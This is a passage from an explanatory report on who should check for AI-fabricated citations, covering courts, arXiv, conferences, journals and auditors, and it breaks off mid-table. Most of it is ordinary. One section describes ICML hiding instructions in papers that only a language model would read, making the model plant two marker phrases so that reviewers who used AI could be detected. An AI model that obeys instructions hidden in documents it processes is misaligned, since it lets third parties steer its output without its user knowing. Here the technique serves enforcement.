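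Courts have mostly accepted this when deciding on sanctions. In *Nuvola*, the judge did not impose any on the opponent, because he had not cited non-existent cases himself. The expectation that he should check rests on other grounds, such as the obligation to answer the other side's arguments. In *Landberg*, Judge Valerie Brathwaite Nelson cited lawyers' position as officers of the court, which gives them responsibilities to the court as well as to their clients.

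A court also doesn't need Rule 11 to refuse a request for fees, because it has discretion over whether to award them and can take the opponent's diligence into account. The appeals court in *Torres Campos* likewise had discretion to overlook the forfeiture but declined to. These answers are reasonable, but they don't give the opponent a clear standard. A "basic" check will find a citation to a case that doesn't exist, but it may miss a real case that doesn't say what the filing claims, and no judge in these cases has said how many of those errors an opponent must catch.

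### Fees as a reward for finding errors

Each side in a US lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, so an order that one side pay the other's fees is valuable. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) compares cases in which courts awarded fees to lawyers who found fake citations with cases in which lawyers noticed them too late or not at all.

| Case | What the lawyer seeking fees had done | Court's decision on fees |
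|---|---|---|
| *Support Community v. MPH International* (California, October 2025) | Told the other side about defective citations | Awarded fees for dealing with them after responding to the motion |
| *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* (New York, February 2026) | Asked the other side to correct its brief, then wrote to the judge when it didn't | Gave permission to apply for fees |
| *Montes v. Suns Legacy Partners* (Arizona, March 2026) | Identified fakes in several filings and asked for sanctions | Awarded fees for finding them and for the sanctions motion |
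| *Williams v. Honl* (Oregon, April 2026) | Identified errors in the opening brief on appeal | Awarded just over $8,000 |
| *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty* (New York, April 2026) | Raised the fakes only after two other defendants and the judge had | Refused |
| *Noland* (California, September 2025) | Missed the fakes | Refused |

This resembles Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's proposal to let whoever takes a precaution recover its cost. The filer still has a reason to check, because she pays for her opponent's work if she doesn't. In *Jimenez-Fogarty*, the filer also doesn't pay twice for the same discovery. The third defendant's lawyers had no evidence of time spent on the fake cases, and their reply brief hadn't mentioned those cases.

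But an opponent can't recover the cost of checking a brief if she finds no errors. Suppose a full check costs $1,200 and one brief in 40 contains a fake case. A lawyer who checks all 40 spends $48,000 to find one, and an award like the $8,000 in *Williams*, which also covered other work on the appeal, would repay only a small part of that. Fee awards therefore encourage lawyers to report and document the errors they find, but an opponent's main incentive to check routinely is still the chance to win.

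Fee awards can also reward delay, because an opponent who waits to point out errors can bill for more work, while telling the filer immediately may let her withdraw the brief before anyone spends much on it. Courts limit this by awarding only reasonable fees, and in *Flycatcher* the lawyer who had first written privately to the other side still got permission to seek them. A private warning can work even with a large firm. In April 2026 the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner told its opponent, Sullivan & Cromwell, about errors in an emergency bankruptcy motion. Sullivan & Cromwell, whose lawyers hadn't followed its AI policies and training, reviewed its filings, told the court about the errors and submitted a corrected motion.

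Some courts have imposed consequences that matter more to the client than fees. The judge in *Support Community* let the defendant refile its motion without the fake cases but barred it from replacing them with new authorities. In *Flycatcher*, the judge entered judgment against a client whose lawyer had repeatedly filed AI-generated submissions and given untruthful answers. These measures give clients a reason to choose careful lawyers, but clients usually can't tell whether their lawyers open the cases they cite. The courts in *Noland* and *Whiting* spared the clients for lack of evidence that they had taken part.

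### When the judge has to check

The judge is the last person who can catch a fake case before it affects a decision. In *Whiting*, the judges had to verify each citation to decide on the penalty. The *Noland* court spent what it called excessive time looking for authorities that didn't exist and then researching the issues without the plaintiff's help. This extra work also delays other litigants' cases.

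A judge is in the same position as the council officer with 50 memos on his desk, so courts try to shift the work of checking to others. The *Nuvola* court objected to being "the last line of defense". But judges can't hand over all of it. In *Noland*, *Dec* and *Landberg*, the courts found errors that opposing lawyers had missed or at least hadn't reported. In *Whiting*, though, a footnote in the City's brief led the judges to ask questions.

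A judge who issues an order is also a producer, and the recipients include every later court that might rely on it. In *Torres Campos*, the false citations reached the judge in a lawyer's draft, but such citations sometimes come from the judge's own staff. In October 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, acknowledged that staff had used AI to help draft orders that the judges had withdrawn after lawyers pointed out errors. Demir notes that Charlotin's database now includes judges' own orders. California requires its courts to adopt AI policies that address hallucinated output.

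Rule 11 doesn't apply to judges, so the remedies for an error in a judge's order are withdrawal and appeal, and both depend on someone noticing the error. The lawyers in the case are most likely to notice, but the winning side has little reason to complain about an order in its favour. The losing side can complain, provided that it didn't introduce the error itself.

Even a judge who knows that a case is fake can spread it. Castel attached one of the fake cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his decision in *Mata* as a warning. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and LexisNexis both initially imported its full text and added links to the citations inside it. Within days, the companies replaced the text with an image. Both now put a warning on decisions that discuss invented authorities and try not to link the fake citations.

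### People without lawyers

Many people who cite fake cases in court filings are not lawyers. UNC Law Library reports that, as of June 2026, about 60 per cent of the 1,058 US cases in Charlotin's database involved people representing themselves. According to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), both they and the lawyers who got into trouble had most often used chatbots.

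Rule 11 applies to them too, but what counts as a reasonable inquiry depends on the circumstances. They can often check at no cost whether a case exists, since free websites display a published decision to anyone who enters its citation. Schwartz admitted in *Mata* that he knew this. They will find it much harder to judge whether a decision supports an argument, or whether a later one has overruled it, because the tools that help with this are mainly in databases that charge for access.

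In January 2026, the Seventh Circuit said that AI has "great promise" for people who can't afford a lawyer, but that they must still avoid misrepresentations in what they file (Bott, 2026, *7th Circ. Cautions Pro Se Litigants To Avoid AI-Induced Errors*). Courts have differed over the consequences since at least 2023. In two of the earliest cases in Charlotin's database, both from that year, people without lawyers cited authorities that didn't exist. An Australian court dismissed one person's appeal and imposed no penalty, while a court in Maine dismissed the other's complaint and ordered payment of the opponent's fees.

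When only one side has a lawyer, she can often check the other side's citations more easily than the unrepresented person can, because she has the databases and will read the cases anyway. But if she were responsible for checking, her client would pay for the work and might recover nothing, since a person who can't afford a lawyer may be unable to pay an opponent's either. For the same reason, a large fine may deter such a person less than it appears to, or may keep them out of court. Free access to a citation checker would do more to solve the problem, at least for citations to cases that don't exist.

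### Rules that say what to check

Rule 11 asks for a reasonable inquiry without saying what a lawyer must look up. Three US states have moved towards something more specific:

| State | What the rule would require or requires | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| California | Lawyers must verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate | Proposed by the State Bar as a change to its candour rule |
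| Texas | Signers represent that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Proposed |
| Florida | Filings must verify that legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited" | Adopted by the state Supreme Court in late May 2026 |

Demir described the California and Texas rules as proposals in October 2026, and UNC Law Library reports Florida's change. California's proposal would add a duty to verify to a rule that otherwise concerns what lawyers know, so a lawyer could no longer comply by staying ignorant. The Texas wording covers invented holdings as well as invented cases. It is less clear whether Florida's "accurately cited" covers citing a real case that doesn't support the argument, a kind of error included in 42 per cent of the cases in Charlotin's database.

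All three rules put the duty on the filer. They may still help opponents and judges, because it is easier to hold the filer to a signed statement about particular checks than to a general certificate of reasonable inquiry. But a signed statement doesn't show that the filer made the checks. LoDuca declared under penalty of perjury that the contents of his filing in *Mata* were true.

### England after *Ayinde*

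The leading English decision is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, which the High Court issued together with a second case in June 2025. In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five cases that didn't exist. The council's lawyers noticed, and an earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay the council £2,000 each. In the second case, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI, and 18 of the 45 citations were to cases that didn't exist.

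The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them, as must lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. It also told the heads of barristers' chambers and the managing partners of law firms to take practical measures, since guidance alone had not been enough. These leaders, like the firms covered by Rule 11, have some control over how much time lawyers spend checking. Penalties range from a public reprimand to contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, referral to the police.

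The errors have continued. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October 2026. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from 2026 and found at least 25 in England and Wales that involved undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales Court Cases* (2026). In one of these, a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that AI had entirely invented. As in the United States, most of the errors come from people without lawyers, often in employment tribunals, says a Guardian report quoted by guestposter (2026), in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*

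The same report describes a senior Crown prosecutor who cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Lawyers may therefore use AI without meaning to when they search the web. A duty to disclose AI use does little if they don't realise they have used it, but a duty to open every cited case still applies.

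## How does science publishing divide it between authors, reviewers and publishers?

A scientist who signs a paper takes on a wider duty than a lawyer who signs a brief, at least in theory. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires each author to agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, holds authors fully responsible for their manuscripts, including any part that an AI tool produced. On arXiv, where researchers in physics, mathematics and computing post papers before peer review, each author takes full responsibility for the contents "irrespective of how the contents were generated", in the words of Dietterich (2026), who chairs arXiv's computer science section.

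Under these rules, an author who checks carefully but misses an error is still responsible for it, whereas Rule 11 requires only a reasonable inquiry from a lawyer. The author's responsibility resembles strict liability, except that authors don't normally compensate readers misled by an error. The usual consequence is a correction or, less often, a retraction, in which the journal withdraws the paper.

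### arXiv's one-year ban

On 14 May 2026, Dietterich announced a penalty for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check AI output. His examples were references to papers that don't exist and comments that a language model had left in the text, such as an instruction to fill in a table with real numbers from the experiments. These authors can't submit to arXiv for a year. After that, arXiv will take a paper from them only if a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has already accepted it.

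The ban doesn't depend on whether the paper's findings are correct. Dietterich told Nature that authors who don't check such simple things may not have checked anything else. He said that arXiv had punished breaches of its code before but had no standard penalty for careless use of AI.

He made the announcement in a thread on X, not on a formal page of arXiv's site, as Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, points out. Two months later, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder policy to CERN Courier (2026). Under it, suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year. They must first get papers through peer review only "in a number of cases", depending on the offence, and three peer-reviewed papers typically end the restriction.

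arXiv uses a detection program to find suspect papers, and readers can file complaints about papers that are already public. A section chair must confirm each ban, according to The Next Web, and authors can appeal. Dietterich has acknowledged that both the program and the moderators may be biased.

The ban extends to every listed author, because arXiv normally holds co-authors jointly responsible. *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (Grove, 2026) quotes an objection from Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College. Miller says that economics papers pass back and forth between numerous co-authors, and that the rule requires every one of them to check every citation or risk a ban. Such repeated checking would waste effort, but one good check protects all the authors. The joint penalty gives each of them a reason to ask who opened the sources, and whoever added a reference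 can usually check it with the least effort.

Joint responsibility works badly for people who had no say in the paper. In reply to Dietterich, one researcher asked whether arXiv would ban him if someone put his name on a paper without his knowledge. Sigurðsson answers that authors share responsibility only if they consented to appear on the paper. Adding a name without consent is major misconduct, which arXiv would generally refer to the institutions concerned. If one member of a collaboration of thousands posts an offending paper, arXiv will leave the collaboration to identify and punish that member. It may also suspend that member, but it won't suspend everyone.

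### What reviewers miss

Reviewers know the field and could recognise an invented reference, as Chris Rudge did in the Deloitte report, but often they don't. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* lists 100 hallucinated citations in at least 51 of those papers, each of which had passed three or more reviewers. One paper accounted for 13 of the 100. GPTZero gains from a high count because it sells the detector it used and promotes it in the article, but it published all 100 citations, so anyone can look them up.

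Some of them took no expertise to spot. Their supposed authors included "Firstname Lastname" and the pair "John Doe and Jane Smith", and several had preprint numbers ending in XXXX. The reviewers can't have read those reference lists closely.

It isn't obvious that reviewers should have checked every reference. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found a median of 39 references per paper at three large conferences on language processing. At six minutes a citation, the figure used for the housing memo, a reviewer would need almost four hours to look them all up, and three reviewers would each do the same work. They can probably do more good by using that time to examine the paper's methods and results. Sakai and colleagues add that reviewers already have too many papers and too little time, and that a fake reference outside a reviewer's specialism is almost impossible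 to notice.

Peer review seems to remove some of these papers. In the 2025 rounds, 24 to 30 per cent of public submissions contained a reference that Sakai and colleagues' program couldn't match, compared with 18 per cent of the papers the conferences accepted that year. But most unmatched references are real, and reviewers may have rejected these papers for other reasons. Experiments with planted errors measure more directly what share of errors reviewers catch.

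The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs one of those conferences, found non-existent references in more than 100 of the papers it had accepted for 2026. Reviewers had already caught many others, which ACL rejected. An automated system flagged suspect citations in the final versions of the accepted papers, and the conference's senior organisers confirmed that the sources didn't exist. ACL withdrew its acceptance of these papers and later decided that they must go through the normal resubmission process. ACL's rule is broader than arXiv's penalty in one respect, because it covers non-existent references whether a person or an AI system wrote them.

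By then, reviewers and organisers had spent many hours on papers that ACL would not publish. Screening at submission would have saved most of that work. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports that ICLR, another AI conference, screened its 2026 submissions with GPTZero's tool, which flagged 9,000 of more than 700,000 citations for people to check. At six minutes per citation, checking only the flagged ones would take 900 hours, compared with more than 70,000 for all of them. The flagged citations appeared in about 1,000 manuscripts. ICLR rejected every manuscript in which it found a hallucinated reference, but declined to say how many it rejected.

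### What gets past moderators and journals

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Until late 2022, a fairly stable share of titles couldn't be found because of formatting faults or gaps in the databases. The paper uses the rise in that share since then to estimate AI's contribution at about 147,000 references in 2025 across four collections of papers, assuming the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

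They estimate that 78.8 per cent of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, so the moderators caught about 21 per cent. That is better than it sounds, since moderators don't set out to check reference lists. They catch some fakes because manuscripts with fake references tend to have other faults too.

Journals appear to do even worse. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 preprints from bioRxiv, a similar server for biology, to their published versions and found that 85.3 per cent of the non-existent references remained. But this figure covers only papers that journals published, so it may miss manuscripts they rejected because of their references.

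Such rejections may be common. Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software to publishers, told Naddaf and Quill that its tool flags about ten times as many suspect citations in submissions as in published work. The company has a product to sell, and publishers may have tried the tool on their most troubled journals. But Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, says she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She used plagiarism software to find suspect references and then checked them herself. The rejected papers can't be resubmitted to her journal, though they can presumably be sent to another one.

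### The Lancet audit and other counts

In May 2026, *The Lancet* published *Fabricated citations*, an audit by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. Their automated system checked 97.1 million references in 2,471,758 biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. It compared them against four databases, including PubMed, the main index of medical research, and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers containing a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

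The researchers validated the system on 500 records. Practical Neurology notes that this test estimated the system's precision but not its recall, so the number of fake references the audit missed is unknown. It probably missed a lot, because it left out another 28.5 million references that had no PubMed identifier, the number that the index gives each article. HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* (2026) puts these at 23 per cent of the total. An invented article has no identifier of its own, so the audit could catch it only if someone had attached another article's number to it.

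The gap might be large. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central, the archive from which Topaz and colleagues drew their papers, had 8,140 non-existent references in August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. Zhao and colleagues' method may count some real references that are hard to find, but this is unlikely to explain most of the difference. Topaz and colleagues' audit is therefore better evidence of the trend than of the total.

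Other counts cover fewer papers but rely more on people to confirm each case. Naddaf and Quill report that Nature's journalists and Grounded AI sampled more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers, and that the journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist, 22 had suspect references that turned out to be real, and 13 were unclear. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) found 17 hallucinated references at the main American conference on computing education in 2026, up from three the year before.

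| Papers | Share with at least one hallucinated reference | How the count was confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, early 2026 (Lancet audit) | 1 in 277, or 0.4% | Automated system, validated on 500 records |
| NeurIPS 2025 | At least 51 of 4,841, or 1.1% | GPTZero's staff checked flagged citations |
| Five large publishers, 2025 | At least 65 of about 4,000, or 1.6% | Journalists checked the 100 most suspicious papers |
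| Computing education conference, 2026 | 2.3% | Researchers checked candidates by hand |
| Three language-processing conferences, 2025 | 275 of 10,606, or 2.6% | Researchers checked candidates by hand |

These counts use different definitions, so small differences between their rates mean little. GPTZero, for example, counts a real paper cited with invented authors, while Zhao and colleagues count only titles that don't exist. The increase over time is clearer. Sakai and colleagues, who compiled the last count in the table, found only 20 such papers at the same three conferences in 2024.

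### Correction or retraction

Publishers had taken no action on 98.4 per cent of the papers that the Lancet audit flagged. "Most people assume someone is checking," Topaz told ThePrint. The figure suggests that a fake reference that gets past the reviewers usually stays in print, although some of the papers had been out for only a few weeks and the publishers may not have known about the fake references in the others.

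Readers find some of them by accident. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, received an alert that a dental journal had cited his work, but he didn't recognise the cited title. He reported it on a public website for comments on published papers, and two months later the journal corrected the reference. The error didn't affect the paper's conclusions. One of the paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that the team had used ChatGPT to help find sources and had verified them all, but that a corrupted citation had slipped in during drafting.

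Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of American medical journals, would retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. In a commentary published with the Lancet audit, they argue that this might make authors check more carefully. Retraction Watch reports that Topaz favours retraction when the fake references are central to a paper's conclusions, and a correction when they are incidental. His example of a paper to retract is one in which 18 of the 30 references appear to be invented, but 91 per cent of the papers his team flagged had only one or two fakes.

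A fake reference does the most damage when references serve as data, as in a review that combines the results of earlier studies. David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health and Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University argue that a fake reference in such cases amounts to fabricating data, and that journals should treat it as misconduct. In the Lancet audit, review articles had a fabrication rate 57 per cent higher than other papers.

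Judging each fake reference by its role in the paper matches the penalty more closely to the harm, but someone has to read the paper to do it. Retracting every paper with a fake reference takes much less work, though it treats an author who garbled one background citation the same as one who invented most of a literature review.

### Penalties or better tools

David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University who works on research integrity, sees fake references mainly as a sign of other problems. He told Grove that authors who can't be bothered to check their references may not have scrutinised their data either, so he supports both bans and retractions, even for unintentional errors. Miller compares a hallucinated reference to driving three miles an hour over the limit, which deserves only a ticket. He thinks citing a real paper for something it doesn't say is much worse.

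Sakai and colleagues oppose penalties for a different reason. Authors can pick up a fake reference without using AI, because search engines and reference managers sometimes list papers that don't exist. Google Scholar listed a nonexistent paper on attacking language models, supposedly from ACL's 2024 conference, and at least two real papers cited it. Sakai and colleagues would give authors a tool to check references before submission, let organisers run the same tool, and ask for corrections when fakes get through. They point out that conferences accepted the affected papers for their contributions, which a fake reference seldom changes.

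The Google Scholar example supports the excuse but also weakens it, because an author who had tried to read the paper would have discovered that it didn't exist. It also shows why a search result is poor verification. A database may list a fake paper only because other papers cited it, so the entry isn't independent of those citations. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries.

Automated tools bring the opposite risk, of accusing authors who made ordinary mistakes or none at all. In Sakai and colleagues' study, the program flagged 2,950 papers, but people confirmed a fake reference in only 295, a precision of 10 per cent. Precision rose to 77 per cent for papers with four or more suspect references. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors didn't seem to match the publisher's records. In 229 cases the printed reference was correct and the publisher's data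 was wrong. Another 188 were acceptable variants, and many of the rest were reports that people cite in different ways. Only 225 had real errors in the list of authors, most often a missing name. A conference that rejected papers based only on a program's flags would punish many innocent authors, so the manual step at ACL and ICLR is essential.

Whether bans deter anyone depends on how often arXiv imposes them. Reese Richardson, a research integrity specialist at Northwestern, welcomed the policy but told Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) that arXiv would face thousands of such manuscripts a year, each needing a decision and perhaps an appeal. If it acted on only a few, authors would have little reason to change. But a rough calculation, like the one for lawyers' fines, suggests that arXiv could deter many authors by acting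 on a small share of offending papers, provided that they knew it was doing so. If a £120 check removes the risk of a ban that would cost an author £5,000, the check is worthwhile as long as her chance of a ban without it exceeds 2.4 per cent.

Bans will fall mostly on people with short publication records. Zhao and colleagues studied each paper's last-named author, often the senior one. On arXiv, those whose papers had non-existent references had published 62 per cent fewer papers up to 2022 than comparable authors. They may know the literature less well and so find fakes harder to notice. They may also find it harder to meet a requirement that their next papers pass peer review first. Natalie Khalil, who runs a company that sells AI help with peer review, told Nature that banned researchers will simply publish elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this doesn't oblige arXiv to host their work.

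Checking tools can also remove evidence that authors didn't read their sources. Sanders's argument relies on fake references as that evidence, but an author who runs a tool before submission can delete them without opening any of the remaining papers. The more common error, citing a real paper that doesn't support the claim, would remain. A mathematician can sometimes attach a proof that a computer has checked, but Zhao and colleagues say that reliable ways to detect misused citations are still in development. Spinellis, in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, would change how authors prepare documents so that AI can't easily add fake references and publishers can easily check references, but this wouldn't detect misused citations either.

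Tools and penalties work better together. If arXiv or a journal offered every author a free check at submission, authors would fix most honest mistakes before anyone had to judge them. An author who ignored the warnings would have little excuse, so a ban would be easier to justify.

### Reviewers who submit AI-written reviews

A reviewer checks the paper but also produces a review, which the paper's authors and the conference's organisers rely on. ICML, another leading machine learning conference, had two policies for its 2026 reviewers. One banned language models entirely, while the other let reviewers use them to help understand papers and polish reviews. Reviewers who strongly preferred the permissive policy didn't have to work under the strict one.

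*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers enforced the ban. In each paper they hid an instruction, visible only to a language model, to include in the review two phrases picked at random from a list of 170,000. If both phrases turned up in a review, the reviewer had almost certainly given the paper to a model. People checked every match, and the organisers put the chance of even one false accusation at one in 10,000.

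ICML used the hidden instructions to catch 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI but used it in 795 reviews. It removed those reviews. Of the reviewers caught, 398 had been designated to review in exchange for having 497 papers considered, so ICML rejected those papers, about 2 per cent of all submissions. The true number of violations is probably higher, because word of the hidden instructions had spread for almost the whole review period and a reviewer who knew about them could easily avoid detection.

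ICML punished these reviewers for breaking an agreement. It didn't judge the quality of their reviews, so the figures don't show how many contained errors. Rejecting the reviewers' papers also penalised co-authors who had taken no part in the reviewing. Under arXiv's rule, a co-author can protect herself by checking the paper before it is submitted, but she can't check a colleague's confidential review of someone else's work.

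## How does auditing divide it between the company, the auditor and the investor?

A peer reviewer who misses a false reference seldom suffers for it, and readers rarely have a claim against anyone. Company accounts go through a stricter system, largely because investors can lose a lot of money if the accounts are false. The company is the producer, the auditor is a gatekeeper, and the investors are the recipients. The investors pay for the audit indirectly, through the company they own, and a single audit serves them all.

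### Four layers of checking

Responsibility starts with the company's own executives. In 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Under section 302, a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances.

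An executive who never checked the accounts could honestly say she knew of no errors in them, so the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also makes executives responsible for the company's controls, such as a rule that one employee approves a payment and another makes it. Section 302 requires them to certify that they have evaluated certain controls, and section 404 requires management to assess the controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, the auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

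The auditor then gives "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning an error big enough to matter to an investor's decisions. This assurance is high but not a guarantee. She works out where errors are most likely, tests the controls there or only a sample of transactions, and compares the company's records with contracts, delivery notes and confirmations from banks.

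Before the firm can release the audit report, a second partner (or someone of similar standing) who took no part in the audit must approve it. He reads the team's papers and questions its main judgments but doesn't repeat the tests, so his work is mostly review rather than verification. He may notice that the evidence on file doesn't support a conclusion, but he would probably miss a forged contract.

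The last check comes from the regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the audits of US public companies. It inspects audit firms with more than 100 such clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years, examining parts of selected audits. Investors have usually had the accounts for months by then, so inspection mainly deters carelessness, like the council officer who checks one memo in ten and fines the producer.

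### How often inspectors find fault

In 39 per cent of the audits they inspected in 2024, PCAOB staff found that the auditor had issued an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The rate was 46 per cent in 2023. At the four largest US firms, the rate fell from 26 to 20 per cent. The second partner, who has to approve every such report, had also missed these failures.

The finding is about the auditor's work, and the accounts may still be correct. An auditor who accepts a stock list without testing it has fallen short even if the list is accurate, and so has a lawyer who cites a case without opening it, even if the citation turns out to be right. The share of accounts with a material error is presumably much lower than 39 per cent.

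The rate also doesn't apply to audits in general, because inspectors choose many of the audits they review for their higher risk. Some of the change from year to year may come from which audits they choose. A clean inspection is only limited evidence that an audit was sound, since inspectors look at only part of it. The figures also can't be used to calculate the second partner's recall, meaning the share of problems he catches, because they leave out the problems he made the team fix before it signed.

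### Why the auditor tests what the company gives her

Much of an auditor's evidence comes from the company whose accounts she is checking. The PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, AS 1105, and its international counterpart, ISA 500, require her to evaluate whether information the company produced is accurate, complete and detailed enough for her purpose. She can test the information itself or the controls over it.

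Suppose a company owes money on 850 supplier invoices but gives the auditor a list of 800. She could compare all 800 entries with the invoices, find no errors, and still learn nothing about the missing 50. To find those, she has to start from delivery notes or payments made after the year end and look for each one on the list. Omissions from the housing memo are hard to find for the same reason.

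Documents from outsiders can also change before the company passes them to the auditor, as when an employee edits a bank statement. The amended AS 1105 deals with this, and PCAOB's *All Standards Updates* lists a policy statement and staff guidance from autumn 2025 on how to evaluate the reliability of external electronic information. *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1*, an article from California's society of accountants (CalCPA), says the amendments fully apply to audits of the 2026 calendar year. An auditor who relies on the company's controls over electronic information must also test any relevant general IT controls behind them.

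The company may have used AI to produce some of this information. In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body, issued a practice aid on the subject. It advises auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI in its financial reporting, including any indirect reliance through other parts of the business (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*).

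### Specialists and service companies

Some figures in the accounts depend on expertise that an auditor lacks. A petroleum engineer estimates an oil company's reserves, and an actuary estimates its pension liabilities. When the company has hired the specialist, AS 1105 requires the auditor to check the specialist's qualifications and ties to the company, test the data that the company provided, and evaluate the specialist's methods and main assumptions. The auditor doesn't have to redo the specialist's work. Under the international standards, an auditor who hires her own specialist remains solely responsible for the audit opinion.

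This partly answers Htin's example of the hospital whose doctors can't verify an AI tool's findings. A doctor who can't see the pattern the tool detected can still confirm that the tool received the right scan and ask how it has performed on similar patients.

Companies also hand tasks, such as payroll, to outside firms. The outside firm hires one auditor to report on its controls, and its clients' auditors use that report, so if a payroll firm has 300 clients, 300 auditors don't each have to visit it. A Type 1 report covers how the controls were designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, which makes it much more useful to the clients' auditors.

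The report also lists the controls that the payroll firm leaves to its clients, known as complementary user entity controls. For example, only the client knows which employees left last month, and if it doesn't report that they've left, it will go on paying them however good the payroll firm's controls are. The client's auditor therefore has to read the list and check that the client operates the controls that matter to its accounts. Such a list is more useful than a general warning to check the results, because each side can see which checks the other expects it to make.

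### How far investors may rely on the audit

Investors are meant to trust audited accounts, but the law often denies them compensation when an auditor has been careless. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co. It showed a net worth of more than $1 million when the company was insolvent. The accountants supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders but not knowing which ones. Ultramares relied on one of the copies to lend Stern money, and lost that money.

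New York's highest court rejected the claim for negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that a careless slip would expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But the court allowed a claim for fraud to go to a new trial, since accountants who certify something they don't genuinely believe may be liable to anyone they deceive.

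Many US states have since adopted a wider rule from section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute. Under this rule, people who supply false information in the course of business without taking reasonable care are liable to a limited group whom they intend to guide, or whom they know their client intends to guide. They needn't know the names of the people who will rely on the information. They are liable only for losses in the transaction they had in mind or one substantially like it.

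English law reached a similar position in a different way. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency asked about a customer's finances and received a favourable reference from the customer's bank, but the customer later became insolvent. The House of Lords held that someone who gives information carelessly can owe a duty to a person who reasonably relies on it, even without a contract. The agency still lost its case because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility".

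In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Caparo owned shares in Fidelity, an electronics company, and bought the rest after seeing audited accounts that reported a profit. It later argued that Fidelity had made a loss and that the auditors had been negligent. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, either as a shareholder buying more shares or as an outside investor. The audit required by law was meant to help the shareholders as a group supervise the company, not to help anyone decide what to buy.

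The lender who used a consultant's memo to set the terms of a large loan would probably lose a claim against the consultant under any of these rules if she didn't know about the loan. That makes some economic sense, since she couldn't allow for a risk she didn't know about. The lender would have a much better case if it had told her about the loan beforehand and she had agreed to her memo being used for it.

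Auditors have other reasons to be careful. The company can sue them for breach of contract, and regulators can fine them. In the United States, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in a public offering sue the auditor over false audited accounts in the offering documents. The auditor then has to prove that it made a reasonable investigation. Investors who bought later on the stock market generally have to show fraud or something close to it.

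### The UK guidance on AI tools

Like an investor, an auditor who uses an AI tool has to decide how far to rely on work she didn't do. In March 2026 the FRC, the UK's audit regulator, published guidance on generative and agentic AI. It was the first such guidance from any audit regulator, according to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), and it left the human auditor accountable for the audit as before. It creates no new auditing standards, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft points out.

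The FRC divides the risks to an audit into three categories:

| Risk | How it arises | The FRC's example |
|---|---|---|
| Deficient output | The tool, or what someone feeds into it, produces a faulty result | An auditor uploads last year's memo, and out-of-date facts in it skew the result |
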